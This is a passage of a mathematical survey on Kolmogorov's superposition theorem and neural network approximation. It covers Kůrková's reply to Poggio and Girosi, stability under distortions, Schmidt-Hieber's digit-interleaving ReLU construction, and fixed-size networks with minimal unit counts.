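The memo treats learning as the reconstruction of a surface from scattered points. The examples give the height of the surface at some points, and the network has to estimate it everywhere else. This works only if nearby inputs usually have similar outputs, so Poggio and Girosi want smooth units, which also keep noise from changing the output much. Vitushkin and Henkin proved that Kolmogorov's inner functions cannot be smooth. The memo compares these functions to hashing functions, which computers use to scatter similar records across unrelated storage locations.

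Köppen's digit construction illustrates the effect of this scattering. The box at (0.3, 0.9), at the top of the square, has addresses up to about 0.3997, and the next addresses, from 0.4 onwards, belong to the box at (0.4, 0), at the bottom. For the target f(x, y) = y, the outer function of the first round has to fall from 0.3 to 0 between these addresses. Noise of only 0.0003 in the inner sum can therefore remove one of the three terms that should add up to 0.9.

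The other objection is that a network has units of a fixed kind and learns by adjusting a finite list of numbers, whereas Kolmogorov's outer functions are whole curves that depend on f. This objection would hold even if every function in the formula were smooth.

Poggio and Girosi concluded that a stable and usable exact representation "seems hopeless". They did not extend this conclusion to approximation. They wrote that Vitushkin's results leave open whether multilayer approximations exist, and they cited Cybenko and Funahashi for the proof that one hidden layer is enough for approximation.

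### Kůrková's reply

Two years later, Kůrková replied in the same journal with *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant* (1991). She agreed that the functions are highly nonsmooth but argued that both objections disappear if the formula only has to approximate the target. Mathematicians mostly build very rough functions as limits of smooth ones. Examples are Weierstrass's continuous, nowhere differentiable function and Kolmogorov's inner functions, which are limits of staircases.

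Kůrková uses a sum of sigmoidal units, which forms a staircase with rounded steps, to approximate prescribed values on separate intervals. As with the staircase of step units, there is one unit per interval, and the output weights equal the changes in value. Each unit rises almost entirely in the gap before its interval, and steeper units bring the sum closer to the prescribed values.

This is enough because Kolmogorov's proof only requires its functions to take prescribed values on finitely many intervals in each round and to stay bounded elsewhere. The same units can build the outer functions, whose steps have heights that depend on f. Those heights are finitely many adjustable numbers, which answers the objection about parameters.

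Networks with two hidden layers and any sigmoidal activation function can therefore approximate every continuous function f on the cube to within any ε. Funahashi had already reached this result for continuous, increasing sigmoids by replacing each function in Sprecher's formula with a sum of units. Nakamura and colleagues likewise read Hecht-Nielsen's observation as a statement about approximation, in which implementing the functions more accurately brings the network closer to f.

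Kůrková conceded that two hidden layers are unnecessary for density, because Cybenko, Funahashi, Hornik and others had proved it for one. But her two-layer proof is a direct construction, from which she could estimate the size of the network. Replacing the functions in Kolmogorov's finished formula gives no such estimate, and neither does an existence proof like Cybenko's.

### How many units the construction needs

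Kůrková's estimate uses only one round of Kolmogorov's construction but allows more than 2d + 1 grids. With m grids, the outer function takes the value f/(m − d) on the boxes. At any point, the terms from grids whose boxes miss that point add up to at most d/(m − d) times the maximum of |f|, and this bound shrinks as m grows.

Each grid cuts each input's axis into at most m + 1 intervals, and each interval takes one unit, so the first hidden layer has d·m(m + 1) units. The outer function needs a step for every box, and the m grids have up to m(m + 1)^d boxes. The network applies this function to m inner sums, so the second hidden layer has m²(m + 1)^d units.

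The theorem guarantees the errors below for a target function whose largest absolute value is 1 and whose output never changes by more than the largest change in any one input.

| Inputs d | Grids m | Units in the first hidden layer | Units in the second hidden layer | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 220 | 12,100 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 41 | 3,444 | about 3 million | 0.10 |
| 10 | 21 | 4,620 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.96 |
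| 10 | 128 | 165,120 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.10 |

The theorem requires m to be at least 2d + 1, which is 21 for ten inputs. Even with m = 21, the guaranteed error bound is only slightly below 1, the error of a network that always returns 0.

Kůrková did not find such large numbers surprising for general continuous functions, and the metric entropy of Lipschitz functions shows that some exponential growth with d is unavoidable. Still, her construction uses far more units than Lipschitz targets require. The number of units in its second layer grows roughly like ε^(−(d+2)), while Pinkus's argument for one hidden layer needs only about ε^(−d). She hoped that further analysis would show whether two hidden layers can reduce the number of units enough to be worthwhile.

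One set of hidden weights serves every function whose size and rate of change are no greater than those of f, so training has to find only the output weights. Kůrková points out that this turns learning into linear regression. With two inputs and ten grids, there are 1,210 separate numbers to fit, because the ten copies of the outer function share their weights.

### What the reply settles

Both sides accepted that Kolmogorov's own functions are too rough, and neither proposed building a network from them. They also agreed that an approximation is enough and that one hidden layer can provide it. Girosi and Poggio were writing about the theorem's statement, which guarantees exact equality, while Kůrková was defending the method of proof and began by replacing equality with approximation.

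The two sides even arrived at similar networks. Poggio and Girosi recommended hidden units that respond to the distance between the input and a chosen centre. In the simplest version, the centres stay fixed and the output weights can be computed with linear algebra.

Kůrková fully answers the objection about parameters, but the reply is less convincing on noise, because the smooth units still have to approximate rough functions. For ten inputs and an error of 0.10, the outer function has about 1.6 × 10²³ steps along a single line, so their average spacing is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴ of the line's length. Double precision resolves only about 10⁻¹⁶, so a computer would mix up the boxes even if the data had no noise.

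### Distorting the hidden layer

Dzhenzher and Freedman (2025) make the stability question precise in *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* by imagining an adversary who distorts the hidden layer. Each input x produces 2d + 1 numbers, one for each inner sum, and the adversary applies a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse) to them. The network then adds the distorted numbers from the different inputs as usual. The defender knows exactly what the adversary did and may choose a new outer function, but cannot repair the hidden layer.

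They proved that for any countable list of homeomorphisms, there are inner functions that can be distorted by any homeomorphism on the list and still represent every continuous f exactly, given a suitable continuous outer function. This holds even if each input gets a different distortion from the list.

The proof extends Kahane's Baire category argument, using one open dense collection of inner functions for each pair of a target and a distortion. To show that each collection is dense, Dzhenzher and Freedman choose what the inner functions should look like after the distortion and then apply the distortion's inverse. The Baire category theorem still applies because countably many targets and countably many distortions give only countably many pairs.

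It matters whether the adversary distorts the values before or after they are summed. If the distortion comes after, a suitable homeomorphism can turn the five inner sums for two inputs into x, y and three zeros. The outer functions can then produce only sums of the form g₁(x) + g₂(y), which cannot equal xy. Distortions that only take weighted sums and add constants are an exception, because they have essentially the same effect before and after the addition.

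A countable list leaves out most distortions and cannot even include every possible shift. Suppose the adversary adds a constant to each of the five inner sums. With five separate outer functions, the defender shifts each one back. With one outer function, as in Lorentz's form, the addresses from all five grids lie on the same line and move past one another as the constants change. If the outer function must equal 0.3 at one address and −0.3 at another, and a shift brings the two within 0.001 of each other, its slope must reach at least 600 between them. The required slope grows without limit as the addresses get closer.

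This is why the proof does not extend from a countable list of distortions to all those in between. A limit argument would need the outer functions to be equicontinuous, meaning that for any given bound, a single step size keeps the change in every one of them below it. Dzhenzher and Freedman could not establish this, and they leave open whether the theorem holds for all homeomorphisms.

*Kolmogorov-Arnold stability for discontinuous functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) extends the result to discontinuous and unbounded targets. It proves that whenever the theorem for continuous targets holds under a set of distortions, so does the version for arbitrary targets. The outer function may then be discontinuous, and the proof gives no way to compute it. Dzhenzher suggests hardware drift and adversarial attacks as applications. But both require knowing the distortion exactly and refitting the outer function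 to it, whereas the kind of noise that worried Poggio and Girosi is unknown and changes from one input to the next.

### One outer function for every shift

*Kolmogorov-Arnold against bounded translations* (Dzhenzher, 2026) comes closer to their concern. It constructs inner functions and a single outer function that withstand every shift of the inner sums up to a limit C, without refitting. The addresses of different boxes are more than 2C apart, and the outer function is constant within C of each address.

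The result is only an approximation. With m grids, the error is at most d/(m − d) times the largest value of |f|, plus the amount by which f varies within a box. The first term also appears in Kůrková's estimate, and in both cases it comes from stray values contributed by grids whose boxes don't contain the point. A second round to reduce the error would need smaller boxes, and therefore different inner functions, because what remains of f after the first round can vary over much shorter distances.

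Dzhenzher leaves open whether better inner functions could make the result exact. Continuous inner functions cannot, if the same outer function g must work for every shift. Changing the shift of one inner sum must leave the total unchanged, so g must be constant within C of every value the sum takes. These values form an interval, so g is constant on all of it. The same holds for the other sums, so the formula can represent only constant functions.

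Even the approximate version tolerates only small disturbances. With two inputs, 22 grids, boxes of side 0.01 and shifts of up to 1, the guaranteed error for the kind of target in the table above is 0.11, but the inner sums exceed 800,000. The network therefore withstands shifts of only about a millionth of the range of its hidden values. The limit C must also be known before anyone chooses the inner functions.

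### A stable exact formula for polynomials

If the targets are polynomials of limited degree, exactness and stability are compatible. Dzhenzher (2026), in *Algebraic Kolmogorov–Arnold representation theorem for quantum measurement*, writes every polynomial of degree at most k in d variables as a sum of univariate polynomials of fixed weighted sums. The weights can be powers of prime numbers. For two variables and degree 2, three weighted sums are enough, and

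xy = −(1/2)(2x + 3y)² + (13/72)(4x + 9y)² − (1/72)(8x + 27y)².

If the weight 2 in the first bracket drifts to 2.01, changing the coefficients from −0.5, 0.1806 and −0.0139 to about −0.488, 0.1785 and −0.0138 restores exact equality, so a small disturbance requires only a small correction. Dzhenzher proves this kind of stability for measurements on unentangled quantum bits, where the average results are polynomials in the numbers that describe each bit. As before, the defender knows the disturbance when refitting the outer functions.

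These formulas avoid roughness because polynomials of limited degree have only finitely many coefficients. The number of terms grows with the degree. For ten variables, the theorem uses 2,002 terms at degree 5 and 92,378 at degree 10.

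## Schmidt-Hieber's version: interleaving digits with a deep network

Kolmogorov's formula needs 2d + 1 terms because its inner functions are continuous. If they may be discontinuous, a single term is enough and the proof takes a few lines. Schmidt-Hieber starts from this one-term version and changes it so that a deep ReLU network can compute it.

### One number that contains all the inputs

Interleaving the decimal digits of two inputs, x = 0.37 and y = 0.55, gives 0.3575. Both inputs can be recovered from this number because its odd decimal places hold the digits of x and its even places hold those of y.

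Addition can do the interleaving. Let ψ put a zero between neighbouring digits, so that ψ(0.37) = 0.307 and ψ(0.55) = 0.505. Then ψ(x) + ψ(y)/10 = 0.307 + 0.0505 = 0.3575. The outer function g recovers x and y from this number and returns f(x, y), so

f(x, y) = g(ψ(x) + ψ(y)/10)

at every point of the square. For d inputs, ψ puts d − 1 zeros between neighbouring digits, and one outer function is still enough. Some numbers have two decimal expansions, such as 0.4 and 0.3999…, so ψ needs a fixed rule for choosing one.

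Köppen's ψ also spreads out digits, but it is continuous, so it takes stray values in the gaps and needs several grids to outweigh them. The interleaving ψ jumps from 0.30909… to 0.4 at x = 0.4, so it has no gaps and produces no stray values.

A single continuous inner sum could not give every point of the square its own address. On any circle inside the square, a continuous function reaches a highest and a lowest value, and it takes every value in between on both arcs connecting the points where it reaches them. Two different points of the circle therefore have the same address, and g must assign them the same value.

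### Exact for every function

The proof uses no property of f, so the formula also holds for discontinuous functions. For example, if a coin toss sets f to 0 or 1 at each point of the square, the formula still represents f exactly, and g is the same set of tosses rearranged along the line. Any other one-to-one map from the square to the line would work as well.

Ismailov (2020) proved a harder result in *A Three Layer Neural Network Can Represent Any Multivariate Function*. As in Kolmogorov's formula, the inner functions are continuous and there are 2d + 1 terms, but the outer functions may be arbitrary. The three layers in the title are the input, one hidden layer and the output.

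For two inputs, the proof treats the values of the five outer functions as unknowns. Each point of the square gives one equation, in which the outer functions' values at that point's five inner sums add up to the target's value. There are infinitely many equations, but such a system always has a solution if no finite weighted combination of the left-hand sides cancels to zero.

Suppose some finite combination did cancel. The same weights, placed on the corresponding points of the square, would then give a total of zero for every function the formula can represent, as the weights on the four corners did for sums g₁(x) + g₂(y). By Kolmogorov's theorem, that includes every continuous function. But some continuous function equals 1 at the points with positive weights and −1 at the points with negative weights, so its total is positive. Therefore no combination cancels, and the system has a solution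 for every target.

The solution comes from Zorn's lemma, a principle of set theory used to prove that something exists without constructing it. For this reason, Ismailov calls direct application to practical problems "doubtful". Ismayilova and Ismailov (2023), in *On the Kolmogorov neural networks*, later showed that one outer function is enough. It can be continuous if the target is continuous, and bounded if the target is bounded.

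These theorems justify some claims carelessly drawn from Kolmogorov's theorem. Ismailov quotes several papers that conclude from Kolmogorov's theorem that addition is the only true function of several variables. Kolmogorov's theorem does not cover division, which is discontinuous where the divisor is 0, but the extension to arbitrary functions does. Other papers apply Kolmogorov's theorem to cubes without their edges. Ismailov offers the product x₁x₂x₃ as a counterexample, but it extends continuously to the edges, so Kolmogorov's theorem covers it. The function 1/(x₁x₂x₃) does not extend continuously, and only the newer theorem covers it.

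However, exactness for all functions is a weak guarantee. Ismailov's formula represents even discontinuous functions exactly, whereas Cybenko's theorem cannot extend to them in uniform error, because a continuous network cannot approximate a jump uniformly. But the formula relies on outer functions that no finite list of numbers can describe, even approximately. For the coin-toss target, knowing an outer function's values at a million arguments reveals nothing about its values at the others.

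Kolmogorov's theorem is therefore useful because it guarantees continuous outer functions for continuous targets. Without that continuity, one could not approximate the outer functions with finitely many units. Schmidt-Hieber next finds an interleaving formula that passes on the continuity of f and its Hölder exponent.

### Binary digits written as 0 and 2

With plain interleaving, g can be discontinuous even when f is continuous. Take f(x, y) = y in binary. Interleaved numbers just below 1/2 begin 0.0111…, which gives x = 0.0111… and y = 0.111…, so y is almost 1. At 1/2 the number is 0.1000…, which gives y = 0. So g drops from 1 to 0 at 1/2, although f is infinitely differentiable.

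The repair is to double every binary digit and read the result in base 3. The inputs x = 0.101 and y = 0.010 (5/8 and 1/4) become 0.202 and 0.020, and interleaving gives

0.200220 in base 3 = 2/3 + 2/81 + 2/243 = 170/243 ≈ 0.6996.

The odd places, halved, give back 101, and the even places give 010.

Numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 with only the digits 0 and 2 form the Cantor set, the part of the interval left after removing the middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. The outer function has to be defined only on this set. The troublesome binary expansions 0.0111… and 0.1000… become 0.0222… and 0.2000… in base 3, which equal 1/3 and 2/3, so the outer function can fall from 1 to 0 between them without a jump.

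The gaps separate numbers that differ in other digits as well. If two numbers in the Cantor set first differ at the n-th digit, that digit contributes a difference of 2/3ⁿ, and all later digits together can cancel at most 1/3ⁿ, so the numbers are at least 1/3ⁿ apart. With two inputs, then, two addresses less than 3⁻¹⁰ apart agree in their first ten digits. The corresponding points agree in the first five binary digits of x and of y, so neither coordinate differs by more than 1/32. The same argument works for any number of digits, so nearby addresses belong to nearby points, and g is continuous whenever f is.

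If f is Lipschitz, Schmidt-Hieber shows that g has a Hölder exponent of

log 2 / (d log 3) ≈ 0.63/d,

which is 0.32 for two inputs and 0.063 for ten. For a target with Hölder exponent b, one multiplies this by b. The result is below the limit of 1/d for exact formulas with continuous parts, because the gaps take up room on the line. Larger bases waste less room. Decimal digits, doubled and read in base 19, would give about 0.78/d.

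The lower exponent does not make g harder to approximate than f, because g has to be accurate only on the Cantor set. That set can be covered by 2ⁿ intervals of length 3⁻ⁿ, whereas the whole unit interval needs 3ⁿ, and this reduction exactly offsets the lower smoothness. Approximating either f or g to within ε takes about ε^(−d/b) numbers.

This balance fails for smoother targets. Take f(x, y) = y again. Moving from (0, 0) to (0, 1/32) changes f by 1/32 but changes the address by only 2/3¹⁰, or about 0.000034. The same happens at every finer scale, so g has an exponent of only 0.32, although f has derivatives of every order. Ignoring constants, approximating a target with two inputs and two bounded derivatives to within ε = 0.01 takes about 100 numbers directly and about 10,000 through g. Schmidt-Hieber could not say whether the construction generalises to smoother functions. Lu, Shen, Yang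 and Zhang reach the better rates with a related method that finds the cell containing the input and then uses a Taylor polynomial inside it.

### Reading one bit at a time

Cutting off each input after K binary digits moves it by at most 2^(−K). If f never changes by more than the largest change in any one input, the formula's error is at most 2^(−K), half of Schmidt-Hieber's own bound. The cut-off formula divides the cube into 2^(Kd) cells and returns the value of f at one corner of the cell that contains the input, so it is a staircase in d dimensions. The digits mark off a cell, which a single step unit cannot do.

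A deep network can read the digits with one short operation that it repeats:

1. If the current number is at least 1/2, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
2. Double the number and subtract the bit. The remainder contains the later digits.

For x = 5/8, the first bit is 1 and the remainder is 1/4. The second bit is 0 and the remainder is 1/2. The third bit is 1 and the remainder is 0. At each stage, the network doubles the bit and adds it to a running total at the right base-3 place.

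ReLU units cannot compute the comparison with 1/2 exactly because it is a jump. Schmidt-Hieber replaces it with the difference of two ReLUs, a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 around 1/2. Each bit takes two layers with four units per input. One more layer collects the d results, and the next has a single unit, which holds the interleaved number. The last hidden layer has 2^(Kd) + 1 units and computes g by linear interpolation between the values of g at the possible addresses.

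By the theorem, this network has 2K + 3 hidden layers and, for a target with Hölder exponent b, an error of order 2^(−bK). The table gives the size of the last hidden layer for Lipschitz targets with constant 1.

| Digits K | Error from the cut-off | Last layer, d = 2 | Last layer, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 65 | about 10⁹ |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1,025 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 7 | 0.008 | 16,385 | about 10²¹ |

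For ten inputs and K = 5, the other twelve hidden layers have 411 units in total. Reading the digits therefore takes few units, and nearly all of the network's units store the values of f.

The theorem bounds an average error, such as the root-mean-square, but not the uniform error. When an input lies on a ramp, the network extracts a fraction instead of a bit and may return a value from a distant part of the cube. For two inputs, K = 5 and the root-mean-square error, the ramps have a slope of 16,384 and affect about 0.06 percent of the square. Steeper ramps shrink the affected strips but cannot remove them, because a continuous network has to pass through intermediate addresses somewhere. Kolmogorov's proof solves the same difficulty with extra grids. Other ReLU constructions add a small network that controls the output in the strips. *On the Optimal Expressive Power of ReLU DNNs* (He, 2023)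 describes this as crucial for uniform error bounds.

Schmidt-Hieber's network is as small as one can expect for a given average error. It uses about 2^(Kd) weights for an error of order 2^(−K). By his count, Kůrková's network needs more than m^(d+4) weights for an error of order 1/m. With two inputs and m = 32, that is more than a billion weights, compared with a few thousand for Schmidt-Hieber's network. Kůrková's guarantee is stronger, though, because it bounds the uniform error.

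Only the weights after the last hidden layer depend on f, and small changes in f change them only slightly. For Lipschitz targets, the approximation error decreases at the rate P^(−1/d) with P parameters. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that no method with this continuity can achieve a faster rate. Faster rates require packing several values of the target into one weight.

Schmidt-Hieber compares the fixed early layers with pre-training, in which engineers keep most of a trained network and refit only its last layer for a new task. The comparison is loose, because pre-trained layers are learned from data, while the fixed layers depend only on d and K. The network is more like a regression tree, which repeatedly splits the input space and fits a constant on each piece. However, a tree usually chooses its splits from the data, while the network always splits pieces in half.

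Hecht-Nielsen read Kolmogorov's formula as a network with one or two hidden layers and very unusual activation functions. Schmidt-Hieber considers a deep network the more natural interpretation, because his ReLU construction uses 2K of its 2K + 3 hidden layers for the inner function.

### Where the fractals come from

Schmidt-Hieber remarks that the space-filling curves and fractal shapes appear because the formula has to be exact. Exactness requires infinitely many digits, and these produce the Cantor set. If φ (the inner function that doubles and spreads the binary digits) uses only the first five digits, it is a staircase with 32 steps, and two inputs have 1,024 possible addresses.

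Allowing some error removes only the detail finer than that error. The outer function must still take a separate value at each of the 2^(Kd) addresses. For ten inputs and K = 5, the closest addresses are about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ apart. The single unit that holds the address would need 50 base-3 digits, but double precision has room for only about 33. The roughness that hinders computation therefore remains at finite accuracy, because ten inputs are squeezed into one number.

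### Networks that keep the inner functions continuous

*Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (Montanelli and Yang, 2019) keeps all 2d + 1 terms and Köppen's continuous ψ, and replaces each univariate function with a very deep ReLU network. For an error of ε, the number of weights grows like ε to the power −(1 + log₂(d + 1))/2. For ten inputs the exponent is about −2.2, so an error of 0.01 takes about 29,000 weights, ignoring constants, compared with the 10²⁰ numbers that general Lipschitz targets require.

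In Kolmogorov's proof, each round may need a finer grid than the one before. Montanelli and Yang's result holds only for targets that never need a grid finer than a fixed level C, which limits the slopes of the outer functions.

This condition is very restrictive. If the grids stop at level C, the corrections to the outer functions use a finite list of bumps that is the same for every f. All targets in the class are then combinations of finitely many fixed functions, 36 of them for two inputs and C = 1. The favourable exponent mostly reflects how hard it is to approximate the rough ψ, and gives little information about targets that one would meet in practice.

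The constants are also enormous. The bound on the number of weights contains the factor (2d + 2)^(2d^C), raised to the power 2.2. For ten inputs and C = 1, the factor is about 7 × 10²⁶, and raising it to that power gives about 10⁵⁹.

The paper by He proves a better rate for another restricted class. With L hidden layers of N units, the error is of order 1/(N²L), or roughly one over the number of weights. Such results depend on the outer function being simple, and nobody has a good description of which targets have a simple outer function. *The Kolmogorov Superposition Theorem can Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2021) lists this as an open problem.

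Song and colleagues assume much less about the target, only that it is Hölder continuous with exponent b. Their smooth superpositions with N terms have a uniform error of order N^(−b), whereas Schmidt-Hieber's single grid bounds only the average error. As in Kůrková's estimate, the grids that miss a point add unwanted values, here of order d/N, so the guaranteed rate is never better than 1/N, even for very smooth targets.

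With two inputs, their addresses run along one row of cells and then continue at the start of the next, like text on a page. The inner functions therefore have to change with N. With interleaved addresses, one can add digits without changing the earlier ones, and a single φ serves every K.

For a Lipschitz target with constant 1, the explicit bound guarantees an error of 0.1 with 74 terms for two inputs and 659 for ten. These numbers look small because they count only functions, and each outer function has to interpolate the target's values at about N^d cell centres, where N is the number of terms and d the number of inputs. That is roughly 5,500 centres for two inputs and 10²⁸ for ten.

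The smoothness also becomes hard to use as d grows, because each inner function rises by only about N^(−d) inside a cell. With ten inputs and N = 100, the rise is about 10⁻²⁰. A change that small is lost to rounding in double precision when added to values of ordinary size, so the computed function is flat within the cell.

Song and colleagues tested the construction on known targets with up to nine inputs and N up to 1,024, and the errors fell at about the predicted rate. With nine inputs, a single outer function at N = 1,024 would contain about 10²⁷ values. Their algorithm avoids storing them by evaluating the target only at the few cell centres needed for each test point, which works only if a formula for the target is already available.

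## Networks of fixed size that reach any accuracy

Most of the units in Schmidt-Hieber's network store values of f, so the network has to grow as ε shrinks. The alternative is to pack those values into a few weights with very many digits and keep the number of units fixed. Such a network has a fixed size, like Kolmogorov's formula, but it only approximates the target to within ε, like Cybenko's networks.

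Maiorov and Pinkus proved in 1999 that there is a smooth, strictly increasing sigmoidal activation function with which a network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous function on the d-dimensional cube to within any ε > 0. The number of units depends only on d, so a new target function or a smaller ε changes only the weights.

### An activation function that contains a list

The construction, which Pinkus sets out in his survey, starts from the polynomials in one variable with rational coefficients. There are countably many, so they can be listed as u₁, u₂, u₃, …. By Weierstrass's theorem, for any continuous function on an interval and any ε > 0, the list contains a polynomial within ε of that function. The activation function σ contains a copy of each u_m on the interval from 4m to 4m + 2, so u₁ appears from 4 to 6 and u₂ from 8 to 10.

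Polynomials can fall, whereas σ has to rise and stay below 1. Maiorov and Pinkus therefore shrink each copy and add a rising straight line:

σ(t + 4m + 1) = a_m + b_m t + c_m u_m(t), for t from −1 to 1.

σ is a straight line on two other stretches, so two more units can cancel the added line. Three units then produce u_m exactly, and one threshold determines which polynomial it is. Raising that threshold from 41 to 45 replaces u₁₀ with u₁₁.

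Three units can thus approximate any continuous function of one variable as closely as desired, and Kolmogorov's formula uses only such functions and addition. Maiorov and Pinkus replace each inner and outer function in the formula with three such units, then combine the straight-line terms. Kolmogorov's functions are very rough, so a small ε requires polynomials of high degree. These are further down the list but need no extra units, whereas Kůrková's staircases needed more units for every gain in accuracy.

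Pinkus does not recommend using this activation function. In his example σ never rises faster than the logistic function, so the whole copy of u₁₀ rises by less than 10⁻¹⁷. Double precision cannot resolve a change that small, so a computer would evaluate σ as constant there.

### Why one hidden layer is not enough

With two or more inputs, no activation function lets a single hidden layer of fixed width do the same. The reason is similar to the one for xy and the corners of the square. A unit's output does not change when the input moves at right angles to its weight vector. If a network has two units with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, the alternating sum of its outputs at the corners is therefore 0 for any parallelogram with one side at right angles to w₁ and the other at right angles to w₂. With N units, the alternating sum is 0 over a similar pattern of up to 2^N points.

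In the xy example, the directions were fixed in advance. *Approximation error of single hidden layer neural networks with fixed weights* (Ismailov, 2022) shows that with two fixed directions, and under some conditions on the target and the domain, the smallest possible error equals the largest average of such an alternating sum over closed paths. Here the directions may depend on the target, so a counterexample must be a single target for which no choice of directions works.

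Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, use the target exp(|x|²) and replace the differences with derivatives. Differentiating a network with one hidden layer of N units N times, once in a direction perpendicular to each unit's weights, gives zero. Differentiating the target in the same directions gives exp(|x|²) times a polynomial that is never identically zero, whatever the directions. The possible directions form a closed and bounded set, so the smallest mismatch over all of them is positive. Every such network therefore misses the target by at least some positive amount that depends on N and d but not on the weights. Vladimir Lin and Pinkus proved this for continuous activation functions in 1993, and the new proof also covers activation functions with jumps.

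### Activation functions that a computer can evaluate

Maiorov and Pinkus proved only that their activation function exists. *Notes on Ridge Functions and Neural Networks* (Ismailov, 2020) presents a simpler version that may deviate slightly from an increasing function. It needs no added straight lines, so one unit and a constant can approximate each univariate function.

Guliyev and Ismailov (2021) made this version explicit in *Approximation Capability of Two Hidden Layer Feedforward Neural Networks with Fixed Weights*. They number the polynomials with leading coefficient 1 by a definite rule, giving a list that begins 1, x², x, x² − x, x² − 1, x³. They also published a program that evaluates σ at any point.

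With one input, two of these units can approximate any continuous function. Ismailov's notes list the weights for several targets on the interval from −1 to 1:

| Target | Error | Size of the larger threshold |
|---|---|---|
| x³ + x² − 5x + 3 | 0 | 467 |
| the exponential's Taylor polynomial of degree 6 | 0.01 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁴² |
| 4x/(4 + x²) | 0.01 | 2.9 × 10⁴⁸⁸⁵ |
| sin x − x cos(x + 1) | 0.01 | 2.6 × 10⁵⁵⁵⁶¹¹⁵ |

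The largest number in double precision is about 10³⁰⁸, while the last threshold has more than five million digits. A few dozen bits of polynomial coefficients would describe the target to within 0.01, but the method numbers polynomials inefficiently. The number of binary digits in a polynomial's position in the list is roughly the sum of its coefficients' positions in a list of the rational numbers, so a coefficient at position one million adds about a million bits.

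Later constructions, two of which Cheng and colleagues summarise, use activation functions with ordinary formulas. In 2021 Dmitry Yarotsky built fixed-size networks from functions such as sine and arcsine. His construction uses frequencies a₁, …, a_K chosen so that no sum of whole-number multiples of them and π equals zero, unless every multiplier is zero. For such frequencies, a single whole number w can bring sin(a₁w), …, sin(a_K w) as close as desired to any K values between −1 and 1. One weight can therefore store K values of the target function to any desired accuracy.

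A blind search for w would need about 20⁴⁴¹, or 10⁵⁷⁴, attempts if each of 441 values has to land in a window one twentieth of a full turn wide. Yarotsky noted that computing this weight is infeasible in practice even for small problems.

In 2022 Shijun Zhang, Zuowei Shen and Haizhao Yang proved that a network of fixed size can reach any accuracy using one continuous activation function with an elementary formula. Their network has 11 hidden layers and at most 396d(2d + 1) units for d inputs, which is 3,960 units for two inputs and 83,160 for ten.

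These numbers are larger than the older totals, which are 9d + 3 units for Maiorov and Pinkus's network with an analytic activation function and 3d + 2 for Ismailov's. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the older formulas give each unit in the second hidden layer its own first layer, while the totals include only one of those first layers. In an ordinary network, all second-layer units share one first layer, which must contain the units for every inner function. Counted this way, Ismailov's network needs one unit for each function in Kolmogorov's formula and one more for a constant, which makes 16 units instead of 8 for two inputs and 232 instead of 32 for ten.

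### Exactly d + 1 units

Ismailov doubted that his numbers of hidden units could be reduced, because Kolmogorov's formula needs 2d + 1 terms. Cheng and colleagues prove, without using that formula, that for d ≥ 2 the smallest possible number of hidden units is d + 1, with d in the first hidden layer and one in the second.

As in Schmidt-Hieber's one-term formula, jumps in the functions make a single inner sum sufficient. The activation function ϱ rounds negative numbers down to a whole number. To the right of zero, it lists the digits of whole numbers, one digit per unit of length. First come the one-digit numbers in base 2, which are 0 and 1. Then come the two-digit numbers in base 3,

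00 01 02 10 11 12 20 21 22,

then the three-digit numbers in base 4, and so on. Every finite string of digits appears somewhere in this list.

The network works as follows:

1. Divide each axis into M parts. The unit for the input x computes ϱ(Mx − M − 1). The argument is negative, so the unit rounds it down, which gives the number of the part that contains x, minus M + 1. With M = 20, the inputs 0.37 and 0.55 lie in parts 7 and 11.
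2. The weights 1, M + 1, (M + 1)² and so on combine the part numbers into one address r for the cell. In the example, r = 7 + 21 × 11 = 238.
3. The unit in the second layer computes ϱ(N + r). The threshold N is the place in the list where one particular number begins, namely the number whose digits are the rounded values of f in all the cells. The unit therefore returns the digit for cell r.
4. The output weight and a constant convert the digit into a value of f.

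Suppose there are only two cells, with digits 1 and 2. The two-digit numbers begin at position 2, and 12 is the sixth of them, so N = 2 + 2 × 5 = 12. Then ϱ(12) = 1 and ϱ(13) = 2, as required.

The network's output is constant on each d-dimensional cell and jumps at the boundaries between cells. It therefore has none of the narrow strips where Schmidt-Hieber's ReLU network returns wrong values, and its error is at most ε at every point.

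Fewer units are not enough. If the first hidden layer has fewer than d units, the input can move in some direction without changing any unit's weighted sum. Let the target be the distance from the centre of the cube, measured by the coordinate that differs most. Moving from the centre to the surface in that direction raises the target from 0 to 1/2 but leaves the network's output unchanged, because later layers receive only the first layer's outputs. The error is therefore at least 1/4 at one of the two points. So the first layer needs at least d units, and a network with only those d units would have one hidden layer of fixed width, which cannot approximate every target.

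This lower bound holds for any depth and for every activation function that one can integrate over bounded intervals.

Since ϱ is closer to a lookup table than to a formula, Cheng and colleagues also give a network for a simpler activation function, which equals 2^t − 1 for negative t and t rounded down otherwise. The network has d + 3 units in three hidden layers and finds digits by arithmetic. For example, 472.5 rounds down to 472 and 47.25 rounds down to 47, so the tens digit of 4725 is 472 − 10 × 47 = 2. The exponential part of the function is used to divide by a power of the base.

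### Continuous activation functions

The jumps are necessary, at least for two inputs. Cheng and colleagues prove that networks with three hidden units cannot approximate every continuous function on the square to arbitrary uniform accuracy, whatever the continuous activation function. The hard case to rule out is a network with two hidden units followed by one, which computes g(ψ₁(u) + ψ₂(v)), where u and v are weighted sums of the inputs. The function it cannot approximate is the distance from the centre plus a small asymmetric term.

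If a point at least 1/4 away from the centre has the same inner sum as the centre, the network returns the same output at both, although the target's values there differ by more than 0.2. Otherwise the inner sums of all such distant points lie on the same side of the centre's, say above it. Then ψ₁ is higher on both sides of the centre than at the centre, so it takes some value on both sides. Two points on opposite sides with that value of ψ₁ have equal inner sums whenever they have the same v. The network's outputs therefore agree along two parallel segments, while the lopsided term ensures that the target's values do not.

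The smallest number of units for continuous activation functions is unknown. For two inputs, it lies between 4 and the 16 of Ismailov's network.

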